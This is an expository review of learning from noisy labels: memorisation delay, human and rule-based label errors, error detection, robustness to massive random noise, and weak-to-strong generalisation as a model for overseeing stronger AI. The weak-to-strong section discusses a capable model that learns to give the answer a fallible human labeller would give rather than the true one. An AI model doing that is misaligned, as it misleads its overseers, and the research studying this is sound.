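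Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, found a way to monitor memorisation without knowing which labels are wrong. They gave random labels to a batch of pictures, trained the network on it for one step and measured how far the loss on the batch fell. A large drop means the network adopts arbitrary labels easily. Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 per cent noise, this measure correlated strongly (0.88) with the number of wrong training labels each network had fitted.

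Their work also illustrates how much the delay depends on what a network has already learned. They trained one network on clean CIFAR-10 labels and another with 50 per cent label noise, then trained both further on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The clean network took 99 steps to memorise the wrong label, while the noisy one took 2. When new pictures had correct labels, more accurate networks typically learned them faster.

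A high loss therefore indicates that a label conflicts with the patterns the network has learned, but the label may still be correct. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 for two pictures labelled "dog". One is an ordinary cat with the wrong label, and the other is a hairless dog photographed from above. Both have a loss of 3.0, so the loss alone cannot be used to identify the wrong label. Discarding both pictures would remove the error, but also one of the few examples that could teach the network about unusual dogs. Liu and colleagues add that the examples a network selects as clean tend to be easy ones, which produce small gradients that slow learning, and which may be too uniform to prepare the network for new pictures.

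Some methods use more than the loss to reduce this problem. Pickler and colleagues found that the margin, which is the score of the strongest rival class minus the score of the recorded label, often works better than the loss. Suppose a network gives a mislabelled picture a probability of 0.8 for its true class and 0.2 for its recorded label. It gives a difficult but correctly labelled picture 0.10 for its label, 0.12 for the strongest rival and the rest spread over many classes. The difficult picture has the higher loss, 2.30 against 1.61, but the smaller margin, $\ln(0.12/0.10)=0.18$ against $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$. The margin can thus distinguish pictures for which the network favours no class strongly from those for which it strongly favours a class other than the label. It doesn't help with the hairless dog if the network strongly favours "cat".

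*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts examples into three groups instead of two. It summarises each picture's past predictions in four averages, from early to recent, and compares the predictions for two altered versions of the picture. If the loss falls steadily and both versions get the same answers, it treats the label as clean. If the loss falls steadily but the answers differ, the picture probably lies near a boundary between classes, and the program uses its label more cautiously. If the loss doesn't fall steadily, it treats the label as wrong. It could therefore reject a rare but correctly labelled example that the network is slow to learn.

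### Errors made by people

Random flips are an easy test because the wrong labels follow no pattern. To find out whether the delay also occurs with human errors, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Three people labelled each picture, and all three agreed on 60 per cent of them. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, includes several sets of labels. The error rate is 9.03 per cent for the majority vote and about 18 per cent for one person's labels. It is 40.21 per cent for the "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one person gave one.

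Some errors were much more common than others. People often confused trucks with cars, and animals with other animals. Wei and colleagues also divided each class into five groups of similar pictures and found that the pattern of errors varied between groups much more than would be expected by chance.

The researchers then made synthetic labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but chose at random which pictures to mislabel. ResNet-34 reached a test accuracy of 77.69 per cent with the worst human labels and 9 points more with the matching synthetic ones. It reached 87.77 per cent with the majority-vote labels and 4.35 points more with their synthetic match. Since the rates of confusion were the same, the difference must come from which pictures had the wrong labels.

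The network also became confident in wrong labels more easily when people had made the errors. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to mislabel ambiguous or misleading pictures. If a blurred truck looks like a car, the features the network has learned already favour "car", so it learns the wrong label easily. They call this memorisation, but some of it is probably the network learning systematic errors, such as labelling most trucks of a certain shape as cars.

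The size of the gap depends on the training method. With early-learning regularisation, the network did slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones, and with DivideMix the difference was less than half a point. On CIFAR-100N, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gap for ordinary training was 1.2 points. Some of the "errors" in CIFAR-100N are debatable. For example, the official label for a photo of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", so the answer "man" counts as wrong.

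### Errors that follow a rule

Language models fine-tuned to classify text show a similar contrast. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that when label errors are random, BERT quickly learns the general pattern, then goes through a long settling phase before it starts to memorise the wrong labels. A pretrained image network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 began memorising wrong labels at once. The paper attributes the difference mostly to BERT's pretraining.

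Zhu randomised labels on news articles covering four topics. With 70 per cent of the labels wrong, BERT's accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points. This is understandable because the correct label was still the most common, appearing 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent for each wrong one.

The result was much worse when simple rules produced the labels. For news in Hausa and Yorùbá, one rule assigned the topic "Africa" to texts containing the name of an African country or its capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35 points lower than with clean labels. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the Hausa dataset had about 2,000 training texts and the English one 108,000. But the losses also suggest that the type of error mattered. Zhu measured how often a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen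 correct one when training stopped. The figure was 95.7 per cent for the random errors, 76.6 per cent for Yorùbá and 65.2 per cent for Hausa, where 50 per cent would mean that the loss didn't help to distinguish wrong labels from correct ones.

A model can learn a rule such as "texts that mention Nairobi are about Africa" as easily as a correct pattern. In three of Zhu's later tests, models trained on labels made by such rules repeated the rules' mistakes on new texts much more often than models trained on clean labels did. Early stopping with a noisy held-out set fails here, because a model that has learned the faulty rule will match the faulty held-out labels.

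*NoiseBench* (2024) found the same difference in timing in models that mark the names of people, places and organisations. The models memorised simulated errors only after a delay, but immediately began to fit errors from crowd workers, automatic rules and language models.

Even a few clean examples can solve much of the problem. Zhu used eight English datasets to test several methods designed for labels produced by rules. Without any clean examples for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, none of the methods clearly beat the rules themselves. With more than about ten clean examples per class, fine-tuning on those examples alone beat the special methods on most datasets.

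### How many errors detection finds

In the benchmark by Pickler and colleagues, each method ranks all training examples by how likely they are to be mislabelled. A person then checks the most suspicious ones, as many as there are errors in the dataset, and the score is the share of errors that remain. The table compares ranking by the loss in the last epoch with the best all-round method, which averages the network's probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin.

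| Dataset | Errors | Error rate | Missed using last loss | Missed using averaged margin | Missed by random checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Each class confused with one other | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | Human | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | Human | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 60% |
| Clothing1M | From website text | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 62% |
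| Food-101N | Real-world | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 81% |

Detection is far better than random checking in every case, but real errors are harder to find than errors added uniformly at random. In Clothing1M, a person who checked 38 per cent of the pictures would still leave about 11 per cent of all labels wrong. The majority-vote errors in CIFAR-10N are probably hard to find because voting removes mistakes made by only one person and leaves those made by two or three. Averaging over epochs helps because the score then includes early predictions, made before the model memorised the labels.

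Other recent methods use more than the probability a network gives to the recorded label. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) looks for outliers among the network's internal activations. It finds more errors than confident learning, a standard method based on the network's predicted probabilities. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures the network's uncertainty by how evenly it spreads its probabilities over the classes. In four medical imaging datasets, this uncertainty fell steadily during training for correctly labelled pictures and stayed fairly high for mislabelled ones. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) found that changing the loss function used in training can also make errors easier to detect.

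The benefit of repairing a dataset varies widely. In *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) trained models to recognise difficult sentences, using labels that people had given to whole documents. On a small dataset, filtering out suspicious examples raised the area under the curve (a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance) from 0.52 to 0.86. On a larger one it rose only from 0.8948 to 0.8984, perhaps because the larger dataset had enough correct labels to outweigh the errors. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 11 datasets used to train language models to avoid harmful output. They corrected an average of 6.16 per cent of the labels, such as unsafe conversations marked as safe, and models trained on the corrected data performed better.

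## A hundred wrong labels for every right one

When researchers create label noise by flipping labels, each wrong label replaces a right one, so they can't tell whether the added errors or the lost correct examples reduced accuracy. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the two effects by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and adding $\alpha$ randomly labelled pictures for each of them. They then tested ordinary networks on clean data.

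On MNIST, a four-layer convolutional network trained with 100 random labels for every clean one classified 91 per cent of new digits correctly. Simpler networks did worse, and a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85 per cent with 10 random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, with a ratio of 5 to 1, an 18-layer ResNet had the right class among its five most probable answers (top-5 accuracy) for 70 per cent of pictures.

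### The right label still leads

Some random labels are right by chance. With ten classes, about ten of every 100 random labels are right. Counting the original correct label, the right label appears about 11 times in every 101. The other 90 labels are spread over the nine wrong classes, so each wrong label appears only about ten times.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean one | Share of right label | Share of each wrong label | Accuracy |
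|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top-5) |

A network can therefore score well without identifying any wrong labels. It only has to match the frequencies in the data, as with the ten copies of one question. On MNIST at 100 to 1, that means giving the right answer a probability of 0.109 and each wrong answer 0.099.

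Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that a trained network's probabilities for a new picture tend to roughly match the mix of labels on similar training pictures. When they redrew 30 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the network typically gave the true class a probability of about 0.73 and each other class about 0.03, close to the frequencies in the data.

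### Why the wrong labels cancel

At the start of training, the model gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the pushes from random labels cancel. Among 100 random labels, about ten match any given class and push its score up by a total of $10\times0.9=9$, while the other 90 push it down by $90\times0.1=9$. This leaves only the push from the one clean label. Averaging over all 101 labels shrinks that push to about a hundredth of its usual size but doesn't change its direction.

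The random labels cancel each other out completely only at the start. Once the model gives the right class a probability above 0.1, they begin to push it back down, and this balances the upward push from the clean labels at 0.109.

Random labels also cancel only on average, and each training step uses a small batch. Rolnick and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures, about 13 of each digit. At 100 to 1, about 1.4 of those 13 have the right label and about 1.3 have each wrong label, while chance typically changes such counts by about one. A single step is therefore mostly noise, and the right label's lead has an effect only over many steps. Rolnick and colleagues describe label noise as reducing the effective batch size, since a batch contains only one or two clean examples on average.

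If this explanation is right, larger batches should help. The researchers compared batches of 32 to 256 pictures and found that larger ones did make networks more robust. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on clean examples with the average loss that the noisy labels would produce. For $m$ classes, with $\hat y_k$ as the network's probability for class $k$, this loss is

$$H_\alpha=-\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big(\ln \hat y_{\text{true}}+\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ln \hat y_k\Big),$$

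averaged over the pictures. With this loss, accuracy no longer fell as $\alpha$ rose. Smaller steps also help, presumably because the errors of successive steps then have more chance to cancel. The best step size fell as noise increased, and the researchers chose the best of four sizes at each noise level. A network trained with its usual settings might do worse.

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) measured the cancellation in an untrained GPT-2 by replacing some of the words it had to predict with random ones. The gradients from clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. Those from corrupted examples were unrelated, with a similarity of 0.001. At 50 per cent corruption, doubling the batch from four examples to eight made the combined clean gradient 1.9 times as large. The combined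 corrupted gradient grew only 1.45 times as large, close to the factor of about $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, expected of quantities that vary independently. In full training runs at this noise level, GPT-2 failed to converge until the researchers made the batch twelve times larger.

### How much clean data it takes

The right label's lead over each wrong label is reliable only if there are enough examples. Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels to train a convolutional network to 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Accuracy fell quickly with less data than this, and more data helped little.

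A rough calculation gives nearly the same growth. Suppose a class has $n$ clean examples and $\alpha n$ randomly labelled ones. The right label leads each wrong label by about $n$, while chance changes the counts by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{n(1+\alpha)}$. The lead clearly exceeds this variation only if $n$ is large compared with $1+\alpha$. Going from 10 random labels per clean label to 50 raises $1+\alpha$ from 11 to 51, a factor of 4.6, and the measured requirement rose by a factor of 5.

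The full training set has to grow much faster, from 22,000 labels to 510,000, because each clean example comes with more random ones. This is a factor of 23, close to the square of 4.6. The guarantee Diochnos proved follows the same rule, since the number of examples it requires grows with the inverse square of the right label's lead.

### Why this doesn't contradict memorisation

Networks trained on flipped labels can memorise the errors and lose accuracy. ResNet-34 did both on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy fell to 53.82 per cent with 80 per cent of the labels flipped. Rolnick and colleagues' 10-to-1 dataset had about 82 per cent wrong labels, yet accuracy was 85 per cent. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ. Flipping 80 per cent of the labels leaves about 10,000 correct ones, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept all 50,000 and added about 50,000 more that were correct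 by chance. They concluded that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones.

In their main experiments, each picture appeared once with its correct label and many more times with random ones. This also made individual errors impossible to memorise, because a network can't give different answers to identical pictures. But accuracy was essentially the same whether the researchers started with 2,500 clean digits and added random labels to those digits or to new ones, so the repetition doesn't explain the result.

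In the random-label experiments by Zhang and colleagues, there were no clean examples at all, so the right label had no lead.

Peng and Jin also kept the amount of clean data fixed and drew new random errors throughout training. An image classifier trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with half the labels wrong scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent when trained on clean labels. The small gain probably came from the extra training steps, since accuracy fell to 71.1 per cent without them. With only 100 classes, and therefore far fewer pictures, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 45.9 per cent even with the extra steps.

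### When the wrong labels agree

If robustness depends on the right label being more common than any wrong one, it should disappear when one wrong label becomes equally common. Rolnick and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each clean one. With uniform noise, the right label appears in about 3 of 21 cases and each wrong one in about 2. They then made some wrong labels more common than others, using a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0, where all wrong labels are equally common, to 1, where the most common wrong label is as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until $\delta$ was nearly 1.

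Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, derived the corresponding tipping points for an ideal classifier. If the errors for each class are spread evenly over $s$ wrong labels, the right label loses its lead at a noise rate of

$$\tau^*=\frac{s}{s+1}.$$

For ten classes with uniform noise, $s=9$ and the limit is 90 per cent. In Rolnick and colleagues' 100-to-1 dataset, 89.1 per cent of labels are wrong, which is just below the limit. If all the mislabelled examples in a class get the same wrong label, the limit is 50 per cent, however many classes there are.

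Peng and Jin tested that limit on CIFAR-10 by making every wrong label the next class in the list, so that all the errors for a class were the same. With a third of the labels wrong, accuracy was 88.0 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for random errors. With half wrong, it was 40.7 per cent, compared with 85.4 per cent for random errors. The right label and the single wrong one were then equally common, so the network could do little better than choose between them at random.

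The same distinction helps explain why *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* found that wrong answers harmed Qwen2 far more on reviews than on translation. Reviews had only two possible labels, so every wrong label for a given class was the same, while the wrong translations were unrelated sentences with little in common.

An overall lead for the correct labels is not enough if the errors are concentrated, as in the proof by Kearns and Li. When Drory and colleagues changed 20 per cent of the MNIST labels at random, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent. When they changed the same share by giving whole groups of similar digits the same wrong label, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent, because the network learned those wrong labels. This may also explain why the source of randomly labelled pictures matters. On CIFAR-10, Rolnick and colleagues found that such pictures did half as much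 harm when they came from another dataset, CIFAR-100, as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself, and white noise did none. Few test pictures resemble white noise, so its labels have little effect on them.

Researchers disagree about whether errors between easily confused classes are worse. On MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues found them slightly less harmful than errors biased towards random classes. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found them more harmful than random errors when fine-tuning a text classifier on 2,818 examples, such as support requests. At 20 per cent noise, random errors lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing answers with the ones most easily confused with them lowered it by 7.4 points. However, they trained only one model per condition, and the confusable errors also agreed with each other, so confusability may not be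 the cause. In every noisy run, the model's average confidence was below its accuracy, as we would expect if its probabilities partly copied the noise.

Some models tolerate far less noise. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that accuracy and safety dropped sharply when OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on data in which only 10 per cent of the answers were wrong. Wrong answers may share a pattern, such as careless advice, even if no two are the same, and they would then not cancel out as random labels do.

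### Models that generate text and pictures

Peng and Jin report that language models tolerate random errors well, while image generators don't. When they swapped random words for half of those GPT-2 had to predict, its loss on clean text rose only from 2.87 to 3.59. They also trained diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step, to draw a requested CIFAR-10 class. With half the labels wrong, a separate classifier recognised the requested class in 41 per cent of the pictures, down from 94 per cent.

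Much of this contrast seems to come from the different measures used. Suppose both models copy the frequencies in their data. If half the next words are random, GPT-2 should halve the probability it gives to sensible ones, which raises the loss by $\ln 2=0.69$. With the same share of bad labels, an image generator asked for a dog should draw one only half the time. The table compares these predictions with the measurements. The GPT-2 figures come from runs with a fixed number of training steps.

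| Share of wrong items | GPT-2 loss increase: predicted | Measured | Pictures of the requested class: predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 86% | 84% |
| 23% | 0.26 | 0.30 | 72% | 70% |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 63% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.79 | 47% | 41% |

Both models do slightly worse than the prediction, so neither appears to discount the errors. Peng and Jin attribute the difference between the models to their inputs, since a long text narrows down the next word much more than a class label narrows down a picture. But a small rise in loss can come with a large change in output. If GPT-2 gives half its probability to random words, about half the words in text sampled from it would be random. A classifier avoids this problem because it reports only its most probable answer.

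Noise does much less damage when a language model can recognise it from the preceding words. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2 on ordinary text mixed with separate stretches of gibberish. With 20 per cent gibberish, the loss on ordinary text rose by only about 1 per cent. If the model had been unable to predict when gibberish was coming, the loss would have risen by roughly 8 per cent. Gibberish never follows ordinary text in this dataset, so the model can learn to predict random words only after other random words.

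Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, estimated how much such text reduces the value of a dataset. They trained small language models on different amounts of text, with up to half of the texts corrupted, and fitted the formula

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the amount of text and $Q$ the share of texts left intact. In the corrupted texts, random words replaced half of the original ones. The fitted values were $\beta=0.396$ and $\gamma=0.401$. The researchers take $\gamma<1$ to mean that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than its quality. But $D$ has an exponent too, and the formula implies an effective amount of $D\,Q^{\gamma/\beta}$, or about $D\,Q^{1.01}$. A dataset with half its texts corrupted is therefore worth about half as much clean text. The corrupted texts seem to add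 almost nothing, but they also do little harm to what the model learns from the rest.

Image generators need a way to discount wrong labels, because they have no single top answer to report. Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour (2026) studied flow matching, a method related to diffusion, in *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise*. With 40 per cent random label errors on CIFAR-10, picture quality hardly changed, but a score for matching the requested class fell from 0.938 to 0.547. The researchers compared how well the model could account for each training picture under its recorded label and under every other label, and gave the picture less weight if another label fitted better. This raised the score to 0.894, and on pictures with real labelling errors from the web, from 0.346 to 0.541. The method closely resembles using the margin to find errors in a classifier's training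 data.

In *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025) instead replace the recorded labels with a running average of the model's own guesses, and stop updating the average before the model fits the errors. Like early-learning regularisation, the method relies on the delay before a model memorises wrong labels.

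## A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

Random errors tend to cancel out, but a model's errors usually follow patterns, and a second model trained on its labels could learn those patterns too. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far this happens when the second model is more capable. They expect a future problem in which people may have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using judgements that are sometimes wrong. The researchers used a small model to stand in for the people.

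They fine-tuned the small model (the teacher) on half of a dataset with correct labels and used it to label the other half. Then they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model (the student) on the teacher's labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. The language models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest.

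Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

This measure is 0 if the student performs only as well as its teacher and 1 if the wrong labels don't reduce its performance. The researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student outperforms the teacher.

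In one of their smaller experiments, AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet pictures with 56.6 per cent accuracy, labelled 40,000 of them. The student was a linear classifier on top of DINO, a newer network that had learned from pictures without labels. It reached 60.7 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 63.7 per cent with correct ones, so the PGR is $4.1/7.1$, or about 58 per cent. With a larger version of DINO, the student reached 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent with correct ones. This student was more accurate, but its PGR was only 42 per cent because its accuracy with correct labels was so much higher.

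### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. Even with very weak teachers, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both the teacher and the student.

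In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40 per cent when teacher and student were similar in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training in several steps, with each student labelling puzzles for a slightly larger one, improved the results.

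A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and companies use its scores to train chatbots. On data from ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. That share rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. Burns and colleagues don't know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks.

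### Why the student can outdo its teacher

Their main explanation is that the student already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. If most of the labels fit the rule "say yes when the answer is correct", and the student's activations already distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the student can learn the rule with a little fine-tuning.

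If so, the effect should be absent in a model with little pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, from different points in pretraining. The teachers had about a billion parameters, and the tasks were to judge which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their teacher. Later versions did beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off. Accuracy closely tracked how well a linear probe could read the right answer from the pretrained model, but the design partly guarantees this because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations.

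*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) analysed answers to individual questions from 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, compared with 79.2 per cent for their teachers and 86.3 per cent for the ceiling models, a PGR of about 46 per cent. The students were right on 71.9 per cent of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, and on 42.2 per cent of those that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong. The paper takes the second figure as evidence that students also gain new knowledge from their teachers. Some of those correct answers may be due to chance, because two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

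Students in this study gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the teacher's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy). A theoretical result makes sense of this. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse a simple linear student with squared error as the measure. They split the teacher's error into a part the student can represent, $E_{\text{in}}$, and a part it can't, $E_{\text{out}}$. If $A$ is the error the student would make with correct labels, then

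$$\text{teacher's error}=E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}},\qquad \text{student's error}=A+E_{\text{in}}.$$

The student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest, so it beats the teacher whenever $E_{\text{out}}$ is larger than $A$. Suppose the teacher's error is 5 and $A$ is 1. If the student can represent 2 of the 5, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent 4.5, its error is 4.5 + 1 = 5.5, even though the teacher is equally accurate in both cases. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds that the harmful errors are those that overlap with the student's main internal features.

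Pretraining may not fully explain weak-to-strong generalisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists theories that instead explain it by the student's greater capacity, by stronger regularisation, or by stopping training before the student has learned the teacher's errors.

### When the student copies the errors

Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, plain training on the teacher's labels should make the student imitate the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. In practice training stops long before that, but they saw early signs of this imitation. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell before it had seen the whole training set once. The student can't have been memorising individual examples, because it hadn't yet seen any of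 them twice, so it was evidently learning the teacher's systematic errors.

Stopping training at the best time would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that time requires correct labels. Theoretical work also supports stopping early. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that too much training on a teacher's labels can make a student lose skills it had from pretraining, and *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against too much training.

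A more direct test of copying is agreement, the share of test questions on which student and teacher give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher is right. Suppose a teacher is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions. Its student is right on 95 per cent of those and copies 60 per cent of the teacher's errors. Agreement is then $66.5+18=84.5$ per cent, and the student's accuracy is $66.5+12=78.5$ per cent. In general, if the teacher's accuracy is $w$ and the student copies a fraction $c$ of its errors,

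$$\text{accuracy}-\text{agreement}=(1-w)(1-2c),$$

so agreement exceeds accuracy exactly when the student copies more than half of the errors.

Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, students' agreement with their weaker teachers was consistently high, often well above the teachers' accuracy, so the students were copying some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Small models' errors seem to be hard for a large model to reproduce, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

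The researchers also varied the kind of error while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. For these tests they used linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions from a language model's activations. When the teacher used a subset of the student's inputs, so that the student could reproduce its errors exactly, the student hardly improved on it. When the errors were random, the student did much better than its labels. In a third test, the researchers added random errors to a limited teacher's labels. The student averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy ended up close to that of the teacher's original labels.

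Even a student that copies errors may contain more accurate information than its answers suggest. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on the pretrained model's activations was right 72 per cent of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on the teacher's faulty labels, the same kind of probe was right 78 per cent of the time, noticeably more often than the student's own answers.

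### Adding a confidence term

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. For a yes-or-no question, let $f$ be the student's probability of "yes", $f_w$ the teacher's, and $\hat f$ the student's answer rounded to 1 or 0. The new loss is an ordinary cross-entropy loss, but with a mixed target in place of the teacher's label:

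$$L=\text{CE}\big(f,\;(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f\,\big).$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 so that the student first learns the task from the teacher, then rises to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, plain fine-tuning pushes the student's score down by 0.6. With $\alpha=0.75$, the target is $0.25\times0.2+0.75\times1=0.8$, which matches the student's probability, so the push disappears. If the student's probability is only 0.55, it still rounds to "yes", and the term pushes it up by 0.25 even though the teacher favours "no". The idea is close to early-learning regularisation for images and has the same weakness of also strengthening the student's own mistakes. It also needs some outside information. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which is sensible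 only because they had balanced the datasets.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. Most of the fall in agreement was on questions the teacher got wrong, and in a few settings agreement dropped below accuracy, meaning the student copied fewer than half of the errors. Results were slightly worse for smaller students, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that the method doesn't work on the ChatGPT preference data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B on 21 language datasets. It found weak-to-strong generalisation throughout, but of the changes to training it tried, only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent benefit.

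### Human errors may be easier to copy

One objection to the analogy is that GPT-4 never trained to predict a small language model's mistakes, whereas any model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice predicting human mistakes. A future system might therefore easily learn to say what the human labeller would say instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues point out this difference and accept that it may inflate their results.

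They also tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the teacher's label, so the student could copy the teacher just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is a worst case, since human errors won't usually be written in the prompt, but it does support the objection. The student had the same knowledge as before, but that knowledge helped very little once copying was easy.

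The pretraining data also probably contained human answers to many of the test tasks, which may make the student's knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no human has. The DINO experiment partly answers this worry, because that student had never seen a class label. It doesn't address the first objection, since AlexNet's errors may also be hard to copy. Overall, OpenAI replies that the set-up captures some of the key difficulties and allows experiments now. The researchers suggest checking the set-up with labels from third-grade children.

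*Great Models Think Alike* compared 130 language models and found that more accurate ones tend to make more similar mistakes. A student would therefore have less to gain from a teacher that is also a capable model.

### Newer models and filtered labels

Studies from 2026 try to remove the teacher's errors before the student can learn them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a benchmark with known answers to train a small network that predicts, from the teacher's internal activations, whether the teacher's answer is correct. They then applied it to other multiple-choice benchmarks and kept only the labels it rated highest. The table gives average accuracy on five of these benchmarks. The OLMo2 teacher scored 43.1 per cent and the Qwen3 teacher 52.6 per cent.

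| Student | No fine-tuning | Random sample of teacher's labels | Most trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Filtered labels were nearly as good as correct ones. With the Qwen3 teacher, 98 per cent of the labels that passed the filter were right, so the filter had removed most of the wrong labels and left few for the student to detect.

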